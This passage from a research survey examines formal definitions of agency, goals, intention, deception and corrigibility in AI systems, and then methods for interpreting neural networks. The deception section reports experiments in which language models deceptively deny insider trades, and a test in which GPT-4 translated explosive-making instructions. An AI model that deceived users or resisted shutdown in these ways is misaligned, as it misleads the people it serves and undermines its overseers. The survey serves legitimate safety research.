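Work on language models has gone beyond a single score. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, so failure alone is weak evidence about its goals. The researchers therefore tested the agent's abilities first, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Task difficulty and irrelevant cues that looked like goals both affected its behaviour. Changes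 that left the difficulty the same had little effect, and the agent coped well with instrumental goals, which are steps towards another goal. The researchers also trained probes, simple models that try to read information about the goal from the network's internal activity. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that methods that look inside a network might do better than MEG once they matured.

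### Goals read from source code

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from a program's source code. Their score asks how unlikely it is that a random policy would do at least as well as the program. In slightly shortened notation,

$$g(G) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\!\left[L(\pi) \le L(G^*)\right].$$

The program $G$ carries out the policy $G^*$. $L$ is the expected loss, which works like utility with the sign reversed. $\xi$ is a probability distribution over policies $\pi$. If one in 1,024 policies drawn at random from $\xi$ does at least as well as the program, the score is 10 bits.

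Suppose the task is to set ten switches correctly and a random policy sets each by tossing a coin. A program that gets all ten right scores 10 bits. Eleven of the 1,024 possible settings have at least nine switches right, so the score for nine right is log₂(1,024/11), or about 6.5 bits. The score for five right is about 0.7 bits. A program that gets every switch wrong scores zero, whereas it would get credit under MEG.

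Kosoy and Appel suggest drawing the random policies from a distribution that favours simple ones. If the correct setting is "all up", simple random programs will often find it, so even a perfect program gets a low score. To learn a program's goal, an inspector would look for a loss function on which the program scores highly, but would again have to exclude goals invented to fit whatever the program does. MacDermott and colleagues note that one remedy is to penalise complicated utility functions.

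Besides the source code, the definition needs a loss function, the distribution $\xi$, and prior probabilities for hypotheses about the universe. A hypothesis covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and the theory gives a way to work out which computations the universe is running. The definition can therefore treat the program as part of the world, which Demski and Garrabrant had found missing from traditional models of agents. But the theory constrains goals. In it, running more computations can never make things worse, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones. When a commenter asked how the theory could then describe humans, Kosoy answered that she did not know, though according to a later note on the article, there seem to be ways round the constraint. The definition also gives no practical way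 to calculate the score for a large program.

### Intention

Deception is harder to define because it involves what one system intends and what another believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome as intended if the agent would no longer want to take the action were that outcome certain anyway. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would not want to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

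Formally, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends an outcome if there is some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi \mid W}}\big].$$

$U$ is the agent's total utility and $Y$ is a set of variables that includes the variable in question. The subscript means that, in the circumstances specified by $W$, the experimenter fixes the variables in $Y$ at the values they would have had under $\pi$, even though the agent follows $\hat\pi$. Guaranteeing the outcome therefore makes the alternative at least as good as $\pi$. $Y$ and $W$ must also be as small as possible, which excludes side effects such as Alice's car.

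Applying this version requires knowing the agent's utilities and its own causal model of the world, which an inspector rarely does. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, under which a system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy. They prove that the two versions agree for a system that maximises utility under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

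They tried the behavioural version on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help.

When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended the user to get help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English at a user's request, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user how to make the explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have helped the model identify the text's subject, or shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Under either explanation, the extra sentence changed more than the outcome it was supposed to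 guarantee.

Another difficulty with these tests is that the definition depends on whether the policy changes, but GPT-4's weights stayed the same and only its answer changed. If a changed answer were enough, a thermostat that stays off in a warm room would count as intending to warm cold rooms. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how "policy" applies to a language model.

### Deception

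Ward and other colleagues had already defined deception in the same style. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed that the statement is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the statement is false. Agent S deceives agent T about a statement φ if

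1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

In the paper's war game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

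S then averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. Under the honest policy, which retreats when weak, it would average 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. But if T were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn 3 points every time. This is at least as much as the 2.9 S averages now, so S intends to prevent the attack. When S is weak, T acts as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong. S does not believe this, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. All three conditions hold, so S deceives T.

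By the same reasoning, S doesn't believe that it is weak either, although it has observed that it is, because a belief that makes no difference to behaviour does not count. This rule can produce false alarms. Suppose a navigation system that ignores tolls directs a driver over a bridge because the route is shorter, and the driver crosses, mistakenly believing that the bridge is free. The system intends the driver to cross, the driver has a false belief, and the system doesn't believe that the bridge is free because tolls never affect what it does. The three conditions for deception hold, though most people would call the system ignorant rather than deceptive.

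The definition is exact enough for a program to check. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that goes through every possible setting of a game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. It worked in both of their small games, but they expect exhaustive checking to become impractical in larger ones.

Other definitions of deception are less demanding. *AI Deception* (2023) requires only regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs and that result from optimising for something other than the truth. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Inspectors can apply these definitions more easily to a chatbot, but they still have to decide what "trying" or "optimising" means.

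*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows how behaviour alone can mislead. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it would announce a trade and a cover-up, but by chance rather than because of the effect that combination would have on anyone.

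A language model's output also usually depends on chance. The model gives a score to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A false statement may therefore be an unlucky draw from a model that scored the true answer higher, so Shkolnikov compares the scores instead of the final text. A model may also score a false answer higher for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone, so the test also compares denying a trade that took place, which protects the gains, with confessing to a trade that never happened, which brings no advantage. If the model favours falsehood mainly when it brings an advantage, the advantage is probably part of the reason.

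The same paper examines a guessing game in which a model is supposed to secretly pick a number and reply only "DONE". If the software makes no random choices until the model has to reveal the number, the model is in the same state at that point in every run. If the answer is then chosen partly at random, different runs can produce different numbers. The model therefore had not chosen the number beforehand, and an inspector would be wrong to treat the answer as a report of an earlier choice.

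In experiments on two families of open-weight models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism it seemed to imply. But in other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed the model's preference for a deceptive answer, which is fairly direct evidence of the kind of cause Ward's definition requires. Shkolnikov adds that the strategy may still have come from the prompt or the training data. That matters for explaining the behaviour's origin, but the behaviour can mislead a user whatever its origin.

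The weak point of the causal definition of deception is still its reliance on belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that a language model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A model that says something false may be deceiving someone or playing a character, and the causal definition can distinguish these cases only if the inspector can establish what the model believes at that moment.

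### Corrigibility

An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on five requirements that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. The AI must shut down when asked, not prevent its own shutdown, not seek its own shutdown, create only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal task.

Nayebi studies a game in which an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Neither player sees the full state of the world. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, $U_A = \alpha_1U_1 + \dots + \alpha_5U_5$:

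- $U_1$, deference, is +1 if the assistant waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it or switches itself off.
- $U_2$, access to the switch, is 0 if the assistant's estimate of whether the off-switch works stays the same, and negative if it changes.
- $U_3$, truthfulness, is +1 if everything the assistant says is true and −1 otherwise.
- $U_4$, caution, is 0 if the prospects for a set of unrelated goals stay the same, and falls towards −1 the more they change.
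- $U_5$, usefulness, is the ordinary utility of the task, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The main theorem assumes that the weights decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, that all are positive, and that they satisfy

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The constant $c_{\min}$ lies between −1 and 0 and in effect sets the caution penalty for an irreversible act. Under the theorem, every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, preserves access to the switch, makes only true statements, avoids irreversible effects, and pursues the task within those limits. The requirement about successors does not arise in a single round.

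For example, with $B = 1$ and $c_{\min} = -0.5$, the weights 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy all the conditions. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 20 points on deference and can gain at most 19 elsewhere (12 on truthfulness, 5 on caution and 2 on usefulness), so it waits. If the assistant has learned its utilities imperfectly or plans imperfectly, the probability of failure is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ combines the two errors and $C$ depends on the weights. Here $C$ is 3.2, so with a combined error of 0.01 the probability of failure is at most 3.2%.

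The sum leaves out access to the switch because of a flaw in the definition. The paper counts the switch as working if an order to switch off leads to a shutdown state, but it also defines every state that such an order leads to as a shutdown state. If someone has cut the wires and the assistant keeps running after the order, the resulting state still counts as a shutdown state, so the switch counts as working. $U_2$ is therefore always 0. A sanity check of the kind Freer and Subramanian recommend, such as looking for one state in which the switch fails, would reveal this flaw.

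Defining truthfulness as saying nothing false leaves a gap like the one in the sorting example, where the empty list passes as ordered. An assistant that says nothing satisfies the definition, and so does one that misleads people with carefully chosen true statements. The definition also counts an honest mistake about something the assistant couldn't see as a lie.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds and to assistants that create copies of themselves, provided the copies inherit the same utilities. The extended theorem requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Here $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now. The margin for caution is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the conditions on the weights make $B_{\max}$ larger than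 $4.5\alpha_4$, so $9\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$ and $\gamma$ must be below one tenth. Larger weights don't relax this limit, because both sides of the inequality grow together. The theorem therefore covers only assistants that place very little value on the next round, and its bound on the probability of failure grows more than tenfold with each extra round.

Nayebi proves that an assistant can be corrigible without being beneficial, or beneficial without being corrigible. The one-round design benefits people on average if the human reliably switches the assistant off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and if shutting down at the start is not harmful on average. For language models, Nayebi proposes stand-ins for the five utilities, such as the probability of producing a stop token for deference and checks against retrieved documents for truthfulness. The theorems would apply to these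 models only to the extent that the stand-ins measure the right things. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules.

### What an inspector needs to know

| Notion | What the definition needs | Where researchers have applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (Kenton and colleagues) | A causal model, and experiments that change how the world responds | Worked examples |
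| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Behaviour, access to the environment, and candidate goals | A small grid world |
| Goal of a program (Kosoy and Appel) | Source code, a loss function, and prior probabilities | Theory only |
| Intention (Ward and colleagues) | The agent's own causal model, or its behaviour under interventions | Game-playing agents and GPT-4 |
| Deception (Sahbane and colleagues) | A causal model of a game between two agents | Two small games |
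| Corrigibility (Nayebi) | Control over the assistant's utilities, and a way to measure each one | Proofs, with proposals for language models |

An inspector inside the company that made a current language model has its weights and can try any prompt. That is enough to run behavioural tests and compare the scores of possible answers, which produced most of the results from 2025 and 2026. It does not provide a causal model of a conversation, because somebody has to decide what counts as a decision, an outcome or a belief. To use Kosoy and Appel's score, the inspector would also need the prior probabilities and a way to do the calculation.

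The definitions can also disagree about the same system. Under one definition, a thermostat that always switches correctly is not an agent unless its designers are counted as part of the system, yet it gets the highest possible MEG score for keeping the room comfortable. It would probably score low on Kosoy and Appel's measure, because its rule is so simple that random programs would often implement it. Anyone who reports that an AI system has a goal therefore needs to say which definition they used.

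## Defining what a neural network computes

Claims about which algorithm a neural network carries out also need a definition, and that definition has to cover the steps between input and output. Comparing outputs is not enough, because different algorithms can return the same ones. For example, insertion sort returns the same lists as a function that tries every arrangement until it finds an ordered one.

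Causal abstraction is the main attempt to define what a neural network computes. Each layer of a network takes the list of numbers from the previous layer and produces a new list, with one number per neuron. Causal abstraction matches these numbers with the variables of a short program that a person can read. The network carries out the program if changing the numbers always has the same effect as changing the matching variables in the program.

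### Swapping states between two runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then the third, which gives the program

$$S = x + y, \qquad w = z, \qquad \text{output} = S + w.$$

The hypothesis is that one group of neurons, $L_1$, holds $S$ and another, $L_2$, holds $w$. An experimenter can test the first half with an interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run into another. The experimenter runs both the program and the network on two inputs, say (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), then replaces the program's $S$ in the first run with the $S$ from the second, which is 9. The program still has $w = 3$, so it returns 12. The experimenter then copies the network's numbers at $L_1$ from the second run into the first and lets the network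 finish. If $L_1$ holds the sum of the first two inputs, the network also returns 12.

One successful swap is weak evidence, because a network that works differently from the program can also pass. Suppose the network adds $y$ and $z$ first, and $L_1$ holds that sum. The swap then gives 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, which matches the program's prediction. With (4, 5, 7) as the second input, the program still predicts 12 but the network returns 13. The definition therefore requires agreement on all million pairs of inputs, for $L_2$ as well as $L_1$. For bigger tasks, researchers test a sample of swaps and report the percentage that match the program's predictions.

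Swapping has an advantage over probes, which can find information that the network never uses. A swap changes the output only if later layers respond to the numbers the experimenter replaced.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the general condition:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(M_I)) = \mathrm{Solve}(M^*_{\omega(I)}).$$

Here $M$ is the network, $M^*$ is the program, and $I$ is a change to the network. $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables once the calculation has finished. The map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the program, and $\omega$ translates changes to the network into changes to the program. In the example, $\omega$ turns "copy $L_1$ from the run on (4, 5, 6)" into "set $S$ to 9". The equation holds if changing the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the change and then running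 the program with it.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation does not determine where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns the variables to non-overlapping groups of neurons and lets the experimenter ignore any neurons left over.

The method also works on networks that were not built as illustrations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It got 88% right on a hard test, and its internal states partly matched a program based on logic. A simpler network that got 46% right showed no such match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) returns to addition, using a version of the language model GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers. It compares each layer with five programs: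 one in which no numbers have been added yet, three in which a different pair has been added, and one in which all three numbers have been added. This lets researchers follow how the sum builds up through the layers.

Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so constructive abstraction can be too strict. Suppose a layer of the adder has two neurons, $a = 3S + w$ and $b = S + 3w$, and the output is $(a + b)/4$. Copying $a$ from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 11.25, which is not the result of swapping either $S$ or $w$. An alignment map is a reversible conversion from the neurons to the variables, in this case $S = (3a - b)/8$ and $w = (3b - a)/8$. If the experimenter converts both runs to $S$ and $w$, copies $S$ from the first run into the second, and converts back, the neurons become 30 and 18 and the output is 12, as it should be for $S = 9$ and $w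 = 3$.

Researchers usually train the map, starting with an arbitrary one and adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the program predicts. Training therefore optimises the map for the same test that is supposed to provide evidence about the network.

### Allowing any map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test excludes almost nothing if the map can be as complicated as anyone likes. Under five conditions, every network matches every program for its task:

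- The possible inputs form a list, even if an infinite one, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The program's variables fit into the network in the right order, one per neuron, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
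- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The proof relies on the second condition, under which each state of a layer corresponds to only one input. A map can then work like a lookup table that finds the input for a state, calculates the program's variable for that input, and stores the result in one coordinate, while the spare coordinates keep everything else. After a swap, the map must convert the altered coordinates back into a state of the network, and the third condition guarantees that there is a state that leads to the output the program predicts. An adder that starts with $y + z$ would therefore also match the program that starts with $x + y$, because the map itself would compute $x + y$.

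These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

A theorem that such maps exist does not show how to find them, so the researchers tried to find some. Their first task was to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or neither does. A network with three layers of 16 neurons got over 99% right. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect a layer's coordinates, the network's agreement with a program that compares each pair separately fell sharply in the third layer. With a more flexible map, itself a neural network, agreement was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop that had seemed to show where the network does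 its computation depended on the kind of map used. Even on a network with random weights, the most flexible maps made over 80% of swaps come out as predicted. On one other program they stayed at about 50%, probably because even these maps were too small for it.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A sentence introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, and then begins to describe Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The program works out the order of the names, then picks the right one. The two smallest models never learned the task, but flexible maps could still match them to the program, and these maps matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map matched it almost perfectly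 from the start. The linear map matched it closely only at the end of training.

A network with random weights has not learned to track who gave what to whom, so the maps must have computed this. The researchers found further evidence when they tested a map on names that were not in its training data. The match became poor, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names.

### Many explanations of one network

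Keeping the maps simple does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They kept the network this small so they could search it exhaustively. The possible explanations were arrangements of logic gates, such as "x or y, but not both" or "x without y, or y without x".

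They first looked for groups of neurons that matched either of two such arrangements, and found 159 matches that passed every swap, including some for each arrangement. Then they worked in the other direction and looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the network's parts that reproduce its behaviour without the rest. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each allowed about 536 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates, giving 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another.

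As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search left out the densest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match of the first kind, and none had exactly one circuit explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

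Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that start from different quantities and make identical predictions, and they use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can choose among its explanations the same way. The problem is more serious for an inspector who wants to confirm that a lender's model never infers an applicant's sex, because one explanation might include that step and another might not. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because in these experiments that criterion never narrowed the candidates to one. These networks were all tiny compared with a language model, but nobody has given a reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger ones.

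### Which maps to allow

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, arguing that under a loose enough definition of computation, ordinary physical objects carry out computations that nobody would attribute to them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, see the new theorem as a stronger version of that argument. They accept that if any map is allowed, every network that meets the theorem's conditions implements every program for its task, in the limited sense that someone with the map could control the network through the program's variables. But they deny that every such match is explanatory.

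In their view, a good explanation predicts what a system will do in situations that nobody has tested. Suppose a child can tell whether two pairs of pictures are alike in the sense used above, and the hypothesis is that the child compares the two pictures in each pair and then compares the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the hypothesis predicts that the child will succeed with pairs of arrows. A map that works like a lookup table makes no such prediction, because it has no entries for arrows.

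This gives a reason to restrict the maps. Linear maps are a sensible choice if later layers can easily use information stored linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments in which variables found with linear maps helped researchers predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency. The poor results on unfamiliar names also fit their account. But they overstate their case when they write that flexible networks could not learn the extreme maps, since that was true of only one of the three programs that Sutter and colleagues tried on the pairs task.

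Allowing only linear maps could also hide real structure. Small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear map can recover. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable stored this way in a large language model, but a researcher who uses only linear maps could easily miss one.

Linear maps can produce false matches too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that uses singular and plural verbs correctly. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female, but doesn't connect it to any later part of the model. A linear map can combine this neuron with the direction in the model's state that controls the verb. Copying the combined feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the model prefer a plural verb. The model passes the test for a rule that women take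 plural verbs, although it has no such rule.

The adder can produce the same effect. Suppose one neuron holds the total, $u = x + y + z$, another holds $v = x + y - z$, and the output is $u$ alone. The map $S = (u + v)/2$, $w = (u - v)/2$ passes every swap for the two-step program, yet deleting $v$ would not change any answer. Because $a = 2u + v$ and $b = 2u - v$, a linear map turns this layer into the earlier one, with $a$ and $b$. Anyone who allows all linear maps must therefore give the same verdict on both matches, even if this one seems false and the earlier one genuine.

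Sutter and Yao's team prove that such matches exist whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output, even if the model never connects the two. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They also found examples in real models, including Pythia-1b, which passed the test for the invented rule about women and plural verbs with no added neuron.

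Their other example is a hypothesis that researchers took seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B keeps a "carry the one" variable when it adds two-digit numbers. If it does, swapping "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the variable with rotations. A slightly more flexible map, which also stretches or skews two of the coordinates, found a candidate that did well on these swap tests. But when the team removed those two dimensions from the model's state, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently hardly needs them. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For verb agreement with singular and plural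 subjects, which is a real feature, the two directions could line up.

These false matches worked on examples held back from training, so testing more inputs of the same kind is not enough to rule them out. An inspector also needs other checks, such as removing the supposed variable or trying a different kind of input. *Parasite Features* does not establish how many published matches would pass such checks.

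### Circuits with provable guarantees

Swap experiments and the usual methods for finding circuits test a finite number of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces some of these tests with proofs, using a neural network verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region.

Their first guarantee is that the circuit agrees with the whole network throughout such a region. If $f_G$ is the network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with the rest of the network fixed at constant values, then

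$$\lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every input $z$ within a small distance of some given examples. The number $\delta$ is the largest difference that the researchers will tolerate. To prove this, they join a copy of the circuit to the network so that both receive the same input, and ask the verifier whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than $\delta$.

The second guarantee concerns the parts of the network outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these parts to zero or to average values when they test a circuit, and the result can depend on that choice. Hadad and colleagues instead require the circuit to agree with the network on the given examples for all values of those parts that some input in the region could produce.

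The third guarantee is that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary, which turns out to have several meanings. In their example, six components feed into an XOR, and the network's output equals its second input, $x_2$. The components compute

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR. The circuit $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ gives the right output and fails if any one component is missing, but someone could remove $v_2$ and $v_3$ together. The circuit $\{v_2, v_4\}$ is better, because no smaller part of it works. Yet $v_1$ alone is smaller still. So even a circuit with nothing to spare may be one of several, as Méloux and colleagues found.

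The simplest of their algorithms starts with the whole network and removes components one at a time, keeping any that the circuit fails without. It can stop too early, at a circuit like $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$, unless adding components to a good circuit never spoils it. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when the verifier checks the first two guarantees together, under conditions on the regions and on the values that the components can take. A faster algorithm uses binary search and tends to leave larger circuits. A slower one looks for sets of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must include at least one component from each of these sets, so the smallest selection that does this is no larger than any working circuit, and is sometimes itself the smallest circuit. Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general, as a later section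 discusses.

They tested the method on the kind of image networks that researchers use to compare verifiers. The components were neurons in the network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and filters in those for small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images for guiding a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. The table compares the simplest algorithm with a standard version that checks only sampled inputs. All the circuits from the new version agreed with the network throughout the region.

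| Images | Standard circuits that agreed throughout the region | Average size, standard and proved | Average time, standard and proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.23 seconds and 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.31 seconds and 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.11 seconds and 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

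All of the proved circuits also met the second guarantee, compared with 33% to 63% of the standard ones, depending on the images and on whether the researchers had used zeros or averages. The two kinds of circuit were again close in size, and average proof times were up to an hour and a half. The largest circuits, for CIFAR-10, averaged about 66 filters.

The standard circuits therefore failed often, and repairing them usually required only a few extra components. But a proof of this kind shows only that part of a network behaves like the whole near certain images, not which algorithm that part carries out. Someone still has to match the circuit to a program, which involves all the difficulties about maps. Time is also an obstacle. These networks are very small compared with a language model, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers still struggle with the most advanced models.

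## Proof length as a measure of understanding

The proof that insertion sort works takes about a page and covers every possible list. Someone who knew nothing about how the program works could prove that it sorts every list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 only by running it on all 16.8 million of them. Knowing the mechanism makes the proof shorter. This suggests that we could test how well people understand a neural network by seeing how short a proof they can give of some fact about its behaviour on all inputs.

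Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on small transformers. They wanted to prove a lower bound on accuracy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\big[f(t_{\max}, M(t))\big] \ge b.$$

Here $M$ is the network, $t$ is a random input from the distribution $D$, $t_{\max}$ is the correct answer, and $f$ is 1 if the network gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Each proof consists of a program that calculates $b$ from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. The argument is short compared with the calculation, so proof length here means the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. The program ran in ordinary numerical software, so no proof assistant checked the result.

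Proof length is a poor measure of understanding unless we also consider how tight the proven bound is. An empty proof establishes that accuracy is at least 0%, while running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a bound close to the true accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest, a task called Max-of-K with K = 4. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Each network has a single layer with one attention head, the component that sets how much each number contributes to the output.

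The researchers first worked out the mechanism in one network, using standard interpretability methods, and then confirmed it in all 151. The calculation splits into three paths. The first sets the attention weights, which grow by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number goes up by 1. In the sequence 12, 60, 35, 58, the weight on 60 is therefore about 12 times the weight on 58, and 60 gets about 92% of the total. The second path copies whichever number has most of the weight. It is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, as in roughly one sequence in 7,000. The third path, a direct effect of the last number on the output, makes almost no difference, and neither does the order of the numbers.

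The brute-force proof uses none of this. It runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences.

The next proof uses the division into three paths. Attention produces a weighted average, so in the sequence 12, 35, 60, 20, a mixture of 12 and 35 can, roughly speaking, do no more harm than the worse of the two alone. If the network is right on the simpler sequences 12, 12, 60, 20 and 35, 35, 60, 20, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). The number of cases now grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here 64) instead of the fourth power, and the proof needs about four million times fewer operations.

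To get below cubic complexity, the researchers used the finding that the model gives very little attention weight to any number well below the largest. They assumed that the most harmful such number was always present instead of checking each one. To save work, other versions of the proof replace the attention weights and the direct path with simple approximations and bound the resulting error.

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
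|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with approximations | 2²¹ | 61.0% | 2¹³ |
| Approximations with a cheaper limit on the error | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

The figures for operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two. The approximations in the three sub-cubic proofs hardly change the total computation, because all three still have to multiply out the matrices of the copying path, and the researchers found no efficient way to avoid this. The details of a proof can also matter as much as the explanation it uses. The sub-cubic proof has to add up two worst cases that depend on a shared variable. Computing them separately can give that variable two different values at once, which is impossible and weakens the result. Without a trick that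 recovers most of this loss, the proved accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation.

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much an explanation leaves out. It counts the numbers that someone who accepts the explanation would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely. Brute force treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, so the count is 2³⁰. Across 102 proof methods, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer of these numbers unexplained.

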